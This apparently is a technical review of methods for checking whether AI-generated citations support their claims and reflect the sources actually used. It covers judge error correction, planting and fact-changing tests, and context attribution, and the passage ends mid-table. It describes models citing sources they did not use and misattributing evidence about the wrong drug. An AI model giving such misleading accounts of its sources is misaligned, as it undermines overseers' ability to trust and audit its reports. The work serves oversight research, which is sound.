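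In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC gave eight judges a harder test. They had a report written on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes, and then planted errors in about 60% of its claims. The 19 types of edit included wrong dates, swapped cause and effect, and real links to pages on another topic. One edited claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum, while the textbook it cites defines it as an infinite one. Six language models labeled each of the 624 pairs of claim and source. A human reviewer then checked all the labels and settled disagreements between the models.

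The judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the edited claims, depending on the type of edit. They had most trouble with wrong attributions, understatements and mixtures of truth and falsehood. However, they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The judges at the two ends of this range made rather different mistakes, as one can work out from the published scores:

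| Judge | Supported pairs it passed | Unsupported pairs it passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94 of 115 (82%) | 71 of 509 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 of 115 (53%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |

Leung and colleagues conclude that judges err mainly by being too strict. GPT-5.4-mini did reject a larger share of the good citations than it passed of the bad ones. But the report it checked contained so many bad citations that it wrongly passed 71 pairs and wrongly rejected only 21. Only 57% of the citations it passed were good. With the same error rates on a system whose citations are 75% good, about 95% of the citations it passed would be good.

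Price was a poor guide to choosing a model. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B. Opus scored highest on support, but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, was best at deciding whether a source was relevant. An overseer can probably start with a cheap model and spend the savings on human labels.

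These results warrant caution because the test used a single report and two of the eight judges had also helped to label it. About 40% of the claims were unedited, yet only 18% of the pairs counted as supported, so more than half of the unedited claims were apparently labeled unsupported. Either the original report was poor or the labels are strict, and if the labels are strict, some of the judges' "mistakes" are debatable.

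The relevance rubric also included whether the page gave information supporting the claim, which overlaps with the separate question of support. The judges often disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim. An overseer who asks a judge two questions should make sure they don't overlap.

### Fourteen models and three checks

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had used the same method a few months earlier to compare 14 models. Each model could search the web and wrote reports with citations on research questions, which the researchers drew from a pool of 130. A parser, which was an ordinary program rather than a language model, split the reports into sentences and matched them to links. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the parser applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Each pair of sentence and source then went through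 three checks:

- Does the link lead to a readable page?
- Is the page on the same topic as the sentence?
- Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence?

A program answered the first question, and a language model answered the other two with yes or no.

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 81–96% on relevance, but their scores on factual support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The other three models, which have open weights, often failed to produce a cited report, and their support scores were between 24% and 51%. So a reader who clicks on a link will nearly always find a page on the right topic and may well stop checking there, although the page often doesn't contain the claim.

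Onweller and colleagues then limited two models to different numbers of tool calls, which are mostly searches and page visits. This is how the share of supported citations changed:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average drop was 42 percentage points, while the rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute this to information overload, since a model with more sources is more likely to mix up which source each fact came from.

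How much to trust these numbers depends a good deal on the design. The support check fails a citation if the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain. This is a sensible standard for support, but the researchers call the result factual accuracy. The check also judges each page separately. In the cold answer from the previous section, studies A and B support the first sentence only when combined, so both would presumably fail. The answer would then score 3/6, or 50%, compared with 83% under the human rule. The parser also applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, which probably lowers the scores further.

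The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, or perhaps 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention this limit only for relevance. If the support judge received the same shortened text, it would have marked any fact found only further down the page as unsupported, which would have affected long scientific papers most.

People reviewed 50–100 of the support judge's verdicts to calibrate it, but the researchers don't report an agreement rate. Even if people had agreed with 90 of 100 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval would be 83–94%. A single agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient, which matters more.

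The samples also seem to have been small. One model produced a cited report on 83.3% of questions and another on 16.7%. Neither figure is possible with 130 questions, but both are possible with 30. Claude Opus 4.6's scores at 50 tool calls, 98.0% for links and 61.2% for support, match 48 and 30 citations out of 49. If only 49 citations were scored, the 95% confidence interval for support is 47–74%, and most of Claude's decline after 10 calls could be noise.

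GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% is probably too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. In the main comparison, where the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, 48% of GPT-5.4's citations were supported. In the second experiment, with limits of 70 to 150 calls, 17–37% were supported. The two experiments must differ in something other than the number of calls, perhaps the questions.

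Newer evidence doesn't fit the overload explanation very well. Among the later systems that Singha Roy and colleagues tested, those that cited more documents tended to overstate their conclusions more (a correlation of 0.37). But within a single system, reports that cited more documents were no worse than others (0.03). Even without the added instructions, giving the models the full documents reduced overstatement from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. This study measured overstatement rather than support for single sentences, and it didn't vary the number of searches. Still, it suggests that the models' main problem is reading too little of each source rather than having too many sources.

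### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose an overseer's judge passes 95% of supported claims but also wrongly passes 40% of unsupported ones, and it passes 80% of a system's citations. Write θ for the share that is really supported. The judge's passes come from both groups:

0.80 = 0.95 × θ + 0.40 × (1 − θ)

Solving this gives θ = (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%. As a check, if 73 of 100 citations are supported, the judge passes about 69 of those and about 11 of the other 27, for a total of 80.

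In general, if the judge passes a share p of all citations, s of the supported ones and f of the unsupported ones, then

θ = (p − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models. Both papers state it in terms of specificity, 1 − f, which is the share of unsupported claims that the judge correctly rejects.

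The correction can also raise a score substantially. GPT-5.4 scored 48% in the comparison of 14 models. If the judge had the error rates that GPT-5.4-mini showed on the edited report, the true share would be 50%. With GPT-OSS-120B's rates, it would be 89%. The judge was probably less strict than GPT-OSS-120B, since otherwise Claude Opus 4.5's 77% would correspond to a true share above 100%. The edited report was also full of planted errors, so error rates measured on it shouldn't be used to correct real results. Still, the example shows that a percentage from an automatic judge means little without that judge's error rates.

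To find those rates, people have to label a sample of the same kind of material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and compared its answers with human labels on 164 pairs. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and included the uncertainty in the rates when computing their intervals.

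That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the overseer has 1,000 verdicts from the 95%/40% judge and 150 human labels from a random sample. The corrected estimate of 73% has a 95% interval of about 62–83%. Using only the 150 human labels would give a narrower interval of 66–80%.

PPI++, a method that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with the older formula, makes better use of the labels. It starts from the human result and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two samples:

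estimate = share supported in the human sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large sample − judge's pass rate on the human sample)

The overseer chooses the weight λ to make the result as precise as possible, so a bad judge gets a low weight. In the example, the interval would shrink to about 67–79%. If the judge wrongly passed only 5% of unsupported claims instead of 40%, the interval would be about 69–77%. A poor judge saves little human work, however many verdicts it produces.

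The Rogan–Gladen formula gives no answer when s and f are equal, because the judge then passes good and bad citations at the same rate. When they are close, dividing by the small difference magnifies every error. The formula can also give impossible answers, below zero if p is less than f and above 100% if p is greater than s. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the error rates come from the wrong kind of material.

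A judge that never finds a problem is no use either. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on AI agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that reported a failure rate of 0% although it recognized only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. No formula can recover the true rate from that result, so people have to review the cases.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new material as on the labeled sample. If the overseer measured those rates on a system that makes crude mistakes, they will be too low for a system that makes subtle ones.

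This assumption is most likely to fail when someone has used the judge to improve the system. Gao and colleagues saw a mild case when they had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall. Recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% when measured by ALCE, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% when judged by people. Nearly half of the improvement measured by ALCE was therefore absent from the human ratings.

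In an extreme case, the system could delete every sentence that the judge rejects. Of the 100 citations in the example, 69 good ones and 11 bad ones would remain. The judge would pass all 80, so the formula would give 109%, but the true figure would be 86%. Training a system against a judge has a similar effect, because the errors that the judge misses survive. An overseer should therefore use a different judge from the developer's, keep it private, and label new answers by hand whenever the system changes.

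### Accurate passages about the wrong drug

Human labels don't help if the people labeling are missing the same information as the judge. Suppose a user asks about one remedy, and the answer says "Adults recover about a day sooner," citing a study that found this for a different remedy. A judge or a person who sees only that sentence and the cited page will pass the citation. The same mistake can happen when the page is about a different person with the same name.

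*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) examines this failure in medical question answering. A system answers a question about drug X with evidence about drug Y. Because the document is real and the system reports it accurately, checks for hallucination and support find nothing wrong. Under the conditions most likely to cause the error, rates across 13 models ranged from 8% to 87%. Medical training didn't protect against the error, and models with such training made it in up to 86.7% of cases.

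The researchers deliberately made those conditions difficult. In a deployed system, they found the error for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, and for 13.6% of pairs where the drug was recently approved. When they removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the models stopped misattributing evidence and made it up instead. An ordinary support check is more likely to catch invented evidence, because it doesn't appear in any document.

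Models that cite from memory make a cruder version of this mistake. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested a prompt that required a reference number from PubMed, the medical literature database, for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different numbers, but only 15% belonged to clinically relevant papers, and 79% to papers from unrelated fields. These references would pass a check that the source exists, and a doctor in a hurry might not notice that a paper is about another disease. A judge that reads the paper should catch the error, because here the content doesn't match the claim either.

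For the harder cases, Caruzzo and colleagues added a separate check that the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. It caught 98.7% of the misattributions, and 97% of the answers it flagged contained one. An overseer can do much the same by naming the drug, disease or person in every claim before the judge sees it, and by asking the judge to identify whom or what the cited passage is about. Names need some care because a drug may appear under its chemical name in a trial and its brand name in the answer.

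## Testing whether the answer came from the cited source

In the cold-remedy answer, the sentence "Adults recover about a day sooner" cites study C, and study C did find this. The citation passes the checks for existence and support. But the model may have picked up the figure in training, perhaps from a news story about the trial, written the sentence from memory and then cited C because it agreed. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. By their definition, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

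- The source is among the documents that the system retrieved for this answer.
- The source supports the claim.
- The source had a causal effect on the claim.

A support check tests only the second condition, and retrieval logs can settle the first. The third is harder to test because a faithful citation and a post-rationalized one can look identical. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model knows the answer from training but also retrieves a document that gives it. The model writes "Berlin" and cites that document whether it relied on the document or on its training. It could also take the fact from one retrieved document and cite another that states the same fact.

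If a system writes its whole answer before searching for documents to attach, no test is needed, because none of its citations can be faithful, however well they support the text. If the model writes the text and the citations together, testing them requires changing what the model reads and running it again. Wallat and colleagues give two conditions that a faithful citation should meet in such a test. Adding irrelevant material shouldn't change which documents the model cites for the same answer. Changing the relevant fact in a cited document should change the claim, or at least the evidence that the model uses for it.

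### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the first condition on Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere built for retrieval-augmented generation. They used 1,444 questions from real users that Wikipedia can answer. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers from five retrieved passages and marks the words that each citation covers. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it wrote "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
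2. The researchers add those words to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for them. In this case they chose an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers again, with the altered passage among its sources.
4. If it now cites the altered passage for the same words, the researchers count this as post-rationalization.

In the *Rocky* case, the model named Carl Weathers again and cited passages 1, 2 and the Nixon article. Overall, it cited the altered passage in 12% of usable cases when the passage came from an unrelated question. The rate was 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else. The abstract's statement that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness" refers to the share of altered passages that the model cited in one condition. It doesn't measure how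 many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The researchers also checked whether the planted words had turned the altered passages into real evidence. When the model received only the altered passage, it produced the original words in 14–21% of cases. When it received only the documents it had originally cited, it did so in only 30–43% of cases, less often than the researchers had expected. Answers evidently change a good deal whenever the input changes, so a test that reruns a model has to allow for noise.

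*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with a control. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with open weights, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages.

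The control consists of running the model without the planted words and subtracting:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

The test needs a comparison run without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, then counted how often the new answer cited that passage anywhere. On one set of questions, the model cited the passage in all 69 cases without the planted words, because the researchers had picked passages that it cited. With the planted words, it cited the passage in 58 cases, or 84%. Planting had therefore lowered the rate by 16 percentage points, though the 84% alone could be mistaken for evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

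In their main version, they planted words in a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited, and counted only citations attached to the matching sentence. The control rate in this version is zero by construction, because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model, which always chose the most probable next word, would write the original answer again. The attributable rates were 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The same model can evidently do much better or worse depending on the material, so a rate from a single collection is weak evidence of how a model does in general.

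An overseer can't assume a control rate of zero for commercial systems, because their answers vary from run to run. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved complete search sessions by an agent running on GPT-5.4 and had the model write the final answer again from the same record. Whether it cited a given page changed in 15% of cases. Anyone who plants words in such a system and sees a citation change therefore needs to know how often citations change without any intervention.

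### Why the two studies' rates differ

Both studies took their questions from the NaturalQuestions collection, so their results can be compared. The middle column shows how many cases Wallat and colleagues discarded because the original words didn't reappear in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan kept such cases.

| Passage that received the planted words | Command-R+, usable cases | Command-R+, all cases | Qwen2.5-7B, all cases |
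|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 12% (116 of 936) | 9% (116 of 1,344) | 11% |
| Retrieved but uncited | 57% (273 of 476) | 39% (273 of 702) | 14% |
| Cited for something else | 55% (290 of 525) | 35% (290 of 829) | 13% |

The two models behave about the same with unrelated passages when the results are counted the same way. The remaining gap is in the other two rows, so a general effect of model size doesn't explain it very well. The citation format is a likelier cause. Command-R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the planted passage without dropping another citation, as it did with the Nixon article. Qwen had to drop the correct citation to cite the wrong one. In the second row, Wallat and colleagues also used only passages that Command-R+ had judged relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan accepted any retrieved passage that the answer left uncited.

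How much either study shows about faithfulness depends on how one interprets a moved citation. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the planted passage contains the claim's words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits. A moved citation does show that matching words can determine where a citation goes, even when a better source is available. But the answer didn't necessarily come from memory, since the model could have taken the name from the Ledger article and then put the citation in the wrong place.

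### Training for correct answers doesn't fix citations

Developers now train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. A model trained this way might also learn to cite the passage it used, since careful reading helps with both answering and citing.

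Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all built from the same Qwen model, and found no improvement over that model. On NaturalQuestions, the agents' rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original model. R-Search was slightly worse than the original on all four question sets, but the difference was statistically significant on only one, where it was 3 points. With these sample sizes, the test would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

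This is to be expected, because the reward is the same whether the citation is right or wrong. But the agents had learned to search for themselves, and in this test they had to answer from five passages that someone else had picked. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the questions in one set. The agents' citations might be better or worse when they run their own searches.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training, by penalizing the model whenever its citation follows planted words. That might work, but an overseer would then need a different test, because a test, like a judge, becomes less useful once a developer has trained a model against it.

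### What a model matches when it cites

Four words can move a citation. To find out why, van Dort and Heuss (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with open weights. They ran it twice on the same question, such as what the capital of Uganda is. One run included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" as a document, and the other included an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, from one run into the other, one component at a time, a method called activation patching. After each change, they measured whether the model had become more likely to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop.

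Swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to switch citing on or off, even though the question was the same in both runs. Apparently the model detects early on that a name in the question also occurs in the document, and later uses this to decide whether to cite. If citations tracked where the answer came from, the activations at the answer word should matter most, but they weren't among the most decisive. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, while its answers hardly changed.

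They conclude that citing can be a partly separate process that runs in parallel with answering. This fits the planting results well, but they studied one small model, and larger models may cite differently. They also worked mostly with one document at a time and didn't trace how the model produces the answer.

Some evidence suggests that citations in a newer system also depend on more than content. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of pages that supported the same fact and had a model rewrite one page in two ways, as continuous prose and as text with headings and lists. The prose version averaged 2.7 citations per answer, and the structured version received about half a citation more. In one case, both pages gave the rule that a passport must be valid for six months, and the rewritten page got no citations as prose and three or four as structured text. The two versions differed somewhat in wording,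 so layout may not be the whole cause. Selvam and Ghosh measured only which page the system cited, and don't claim to know which one it relied on.

### Changing a fact and asking again

The second condition, that a claim should change when the source does, leads to a more direct test. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, November 2026) takes a number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages, and asks the model the question again. If the model reports the false number, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, it used its memory. The paper discards cases where the model gives neither number.

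After the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967 in the sources, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple's phone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. This answer is absurd but faithful to the sources. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered 1037, the true date, and cited two passages that no longer contained it.

They tested six models with open weights on 800 questions each:

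| Model | Claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, presumably because they have memorized more. In the four largest of the six models, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. So a missing citation does not indicate that a claim came from memory.

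The percentages depend a good deal on how much the researchers changed the numbers. When they moved dates by 18 to 40 years, the default, the rate was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. It fell to 4.6% and 8.5% with changes of 2 to 5 years, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% with changes of 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures a sensible refusal to believe impossible dates, and the smallest changes probably come closest to ordinary use.

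In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answers included both the false date planted in the source and the true one, with an objection that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as use of the passages. Excluding them would have raised the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

In an early version of the experiment, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. If a model answered 2016, the test counted the answer as memory, even though the model might have read it in the title. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Anyone who repeats the test has to change the fact everywhere it appears.

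Because the researchers edit all the passages at once, the test shows whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's memory, but not which passage the model used. A model could pass by reading study D and citing study C. The test also works only on answers that contain a number the researchers can change, which were about 70% of the answers in the main question set and around 20% in two others.

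Edits that shouldn't change the answer, such as paraphrases, are a useful comparison for edits that should. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a search agent that kept its answer after 92% of paraphrases but responded correctly to only 69% of edits that changed the meaning. In one case, the researchers deleted the sentence giving the birthplace of a museum's founder, and the agent correctly replied that the evidence didn't include it.

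The same idea works for legal reasoning without retrieval. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case fixed and replaced the relevant law or contract clause with an unrelated one. Models named the right authority in 67–100% of their explanations, but on questions about confidentiality agreements, swapping the clause changed the verdict only 43–50% of the time. Some verdicts should stay the same, since two clauses can lead to the same result. But even in the 12 of 30 cases where the correct verdicts differed, models changed theirs only 50–67% of the time. The lowest rates of change, 0–22%, are weaker evidence because they come from a test that replaced only the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text intact. A careful lawyer might not have changed the verdict either.

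### Looking for signs of memory

Changing facts requires generating a new answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a signal that takes less computation to distinguish claims based on the passages from those the model made from memory. They rated each signal by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen memory claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen claim based on the passages. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

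An entailment judge, which checks whether a cited passage supports a claim, did no better than guessing at whether Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from the passages it cited (AUROC 0.53, 95% interval 0.42–0.65). Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote, so the judge still finds support.

This explanation fits ordinary use better than it fits their experiment. They had removed the true dates from the passages, so none of the 35 memory claims matched its cited passage. A competent judge should have rejected these claims, but the classifier gave them higher support scores on average than the claims that did come from the passages. A rubric judge would probably have noticed the mismatch between dates such as 1037 and 1866. In ordinary use, however, the cited passage often contains the fact that the model remembered, so even a perfect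 judge of support couldn't tell that the claim came from memory.

The best signals compared the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages. The passages change the probability of "1037" little if it was already high without them, and a lot if it was low. This comparison had an average AUROC of 0.79 across the six models. Averaging over the whole sentence lowered it to about 0.7, because most of the words aren't in dispute. In practice, a tester wouldn't know which number to suspect and would have to check them all, which lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67.

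An AUROC of 0.79 may sound good, but claims from memory are fairly rare, so most flags would hit sound citations. At best, 45% of the flagged claims really came from memory. If a false flag is as bad as a missed case, flagging pays only when more than half of the flags are right. In general, if a missed case is c times as bad as a false flag, the share of correct flags has to exceed

1/(1 + c)

For an overseer who considers a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 25%. Flagging would then reduce the total loss by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by 7% or less for the other five models.

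The signal shows what the model knew, which isn't necessarily what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims. After the edit, it followed the passages for 191 of these and its memory for 29, or 13%. For the 205 claims where it couldn't produce the number by itself, it followed its memory 3% of the time. Knowing a fact makes a model more likely to rely on memory, but it usually follows the passages anyway. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found much the same with classifiers that read a model's internal states. When either memory or the passage would have been enough to answer, the classifiers attributed 87% of answers to the passage. Abbas and colleagues didn't test methods that read internal states, which may work better.

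### Removing passages one at a time

To find out which passage mattered, a tester can remove each one in turn. Researchers call this leave-one-out, and it is the basic form of context attribution, which traces a model's output to parts of its input. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula:

influence of a passage = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages but this one)

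A study's influence on an answer can be measured by how much removing the study lowers the probability that the model gives to the exact answer it wrote. If removing study C cuts this probability from 20% to 5%, the influence of C is log(20/5), or about 1.4. If the probability doesn't change, the influence is 0. The model only recalculates the probability of existing text, so it doesn't have to write anything new. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) uses a similar measure and points out how much computing this saves.

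A tester without access to probabilities can have the model write a new answer after each passage is removed and compare the texts. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) does this and sorts the passages into four groups, according to whether the answer cited them and whether removing them changed it. In one worked example, removing a cited passage made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited passages changed the output. However, the paper sets the threshold for "influential" at the median passage's score, or at a fixed minimum if that is higher, so in most answers roughly half the passages will count as influential by design. The method also misses influence that doesn't show in the text. If removing C lowers the model's confidence in "a day sooner" from 95% to 60%, the model will still write "a day sooner".

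Redundant sources cause a more basic problem. If C and another trial both found that adults recover a day sooner, removing either one leaves the other, so neither seems to matter. The redundancy test in ALCE fails in the same way. The model can also supply a claim from memory when a passage is removed. Abbas and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores only weakly separated claims made from memory from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.54–0.67. ContextCite, a tool that removes many random combinations of passages instead of one at a time, scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it with.

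Computation is less of an obstacle than it used to be. For ten passages, the method takes eleven runs per answer, which is why Faizan and Alharthi didn't use it on their full set of 7,405 questions. Testing every word of a long prompt would take thousands of runs. But in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of runs needed to estimate all the influences depends on the precision required, not on the length of the prompt. Their proof assumes that the effects of removing several parts at once are well behaved, an assumption they checked only on a small scale.

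### What each test requires

| Test | What the tester needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Planting words | Control over the passages | Whether citations follow matching words |
| Changing a fact | Control over the passages | Whether the claim came from the passages or from memory |
| Removing passages and comparing answers | Control over the passages and one run for each | Which passages visibly change the answer |
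| Removing passages and comparing probabilities | The above, plus the model's word probabilities | How much each passage contributed |
| Comparing probabilities with and without passages | The model's word probabilities | Whether the model already knew the fact |
| Activation patching | The model's weights | Which parts of the model drive citing |

A developer with ordinary paid access to a model can run the first three tests by putting passages into the prompt. This tests the model but not the product built around it, which has its own search and hidden instructions. The remaining tests mostly can't be run on closed models. Abbas and colleagues report that the leading closed models don't expose the probabilities their method needs.

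The simplest test for someone with only a chat window is to ask the same question in a new conversation with search turned off. Models can often answer without looking anything up. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model gave the exact answer to 37% of 3,869 benchmark questions without retrieval, and Qwen3-32B to 19%. If the system can't produce the "day sooner" figure without a search, the figure probably didn't come from memory. If it can, the figure may still have come from the source, because models that know a fact still mostly take their answer from the retrieved passages.

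The source of an answer is easier to test when the facts are recent. A model that finished training last year can't have learned the result of last week's trial in training, so it must have found the result by searching, though perhaps not in the source it cites.

If the chat service accepts uploads, the overseer can also supply the documents. For the cold remedy, the overseer would change "a day" to "a day and a half" in study C, then upload all six studies with search turned off. The change should be small enough to be believable, and the overseer has to make it in the abstract, the tables and any other study that repeats the figure. An answer that still says "a day" and cites C came from memory. The overseer should repeat this in several new conversations, and do the same with the unedited studies. If 15% of citations changed by chance, a given citation would disappear in all three of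 three reruns only about 0.3% of the time. But some borderline citations disappear far more often, and only the unedited runs will show which ones.

This test shows how the model tends to treat documents, not what happened when it wrote the original answer. The model may have seen only search snippets or different pages then, and its tendencies also change between versions. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) asked seven OpenAI models 90 questions written from a buyer's point of view. GPT-4.1 built about half of its answers from memory, and newer models relied on memory far less. A language model estimated these shares by reading the answers, which is a weak method for the reasons above. The paper's argument that companies should care whether AI agents can read their websites also depends on this result.

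### Whether it matters if the source supports the claim

One can reasonably object that it doesn't matter whether the answer came from the cited source. A doctor who remembers a dose and then looks up a reference for the patient has done nothing wrong. If study C is a good trial and found that adults recover a day sooner, it is good evidence for the claim, whether the model read it before or after forming its answer.

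This is right for a single claim that someone has checked. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they write that a source the model didn't use is "evidence lacking confirmatory power". The trial is equally strong evidence whether or not the model used it. An overseer with little time should check whether the source supports the claim before checking whether the model used it.

The objection is weaker when the overseer is judging a whole system rather than a single sentence. Suppose a hospital's system gives the right dose of a drug and cites the hospital's protocol, but takes the dose from memory. Every audit will find the citation correct. If the hospital then lowers the dose in the protocol, the system will keep giving the old dose and citing a document that now contradicts it. The overseer could have found this problem in advance by changing a fact in the source and asking again.

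How the model found its support also matters. When a model reads the evidence before writing its claim, contrary evidence can change what it claims. If it starts with the claim and looks for a source that agrees, it will probably find one whenever the search returns any, even if most studies disagree. That source may be sound, but readers can infer little from it about the rest of the evidence.

On the other hand, a system that always follows its documents will date the iPhone to 1967 if a document does, so an overseer shouldn't want that either. Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should cite "model memory" or omit the citation. A reader would then know to look for a source independently. But the model would have to report correctly where its claim came from, and an overseer would need the same tests to check whether it does.

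## Why a set of good citations cannot show what was left out

Suppose the cold-remedy answer passes every check so far. The overseer still doesn't know what the other 24 relevant studies in the corpus found, or even that there are 24 of them.

### Two corpora, one answer

Two corpora could each contain 30 relevant studies, including the six that the system cited. In corpus A, 24 of the 30 report that the remedy shortens colds. In corpus B, only the six cited studies do, and the other 24 found no benefit. "The remedy works" would be a reasonable summary of corpus A but a badly misleading one of corpus B.

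Suppose the system would write the same answer with the same citations from either corpus. A test that uses only the answer and the cited pages gets the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. A pass would be wrong for corpus B, and a fail would be wrong for corpus A. Even a panel of specialists or a language model far better than today's would make one of these errors, because the information needed to avoid it isn't in the input.

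Real systems can easily end up in this position. The model that writes the answer receives only the retrieved documents. If a search returns five documents, those that rank sixth or lower have no effect on the text. Replacing them all with studies that found no benefit wouldn't change the answer, as long as the new studies also ranked sixth or lower.

The argument applies only when the overseer has nothing but a single output to go on. An overseer who knows the medical literature, asks the system a different question, or runs an independent search has more information, which may well be enough to tell the two corpora apart.

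### What six favorable studies prove

The six citations can still be evidence about the corpus if the overseer knows how the system chose them. Suppose it drew six of the 30 studies at random. Of the 593,775 possible draws, 134,596 would give six favorable studies in corpus A, a probability of about 0.23, but only one would in corpus B. Six favorable studies would therefore be overwhelming evidence against corpus B.

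If the system instead cites only favorable studies, it produces six favorable citations from either corpus with probability 1, so a reader cannot tell from them which corpus it has. The table adds two cases in between, in which the system is 10 or 100 times as likely to pick any given favorable study as any given unfavorable one.

| Preference for favorable studies | Chance of six favorable citations, corpus A | Chance of six favorable citations, corpus B | How strongly they favor corpus A |
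|---|---|---|---|
| None (random draw) | 23% | 1 in 593,775 | 134,596 to 1 |
| 10 times | 85% | 2.2% | 38 to 1 |
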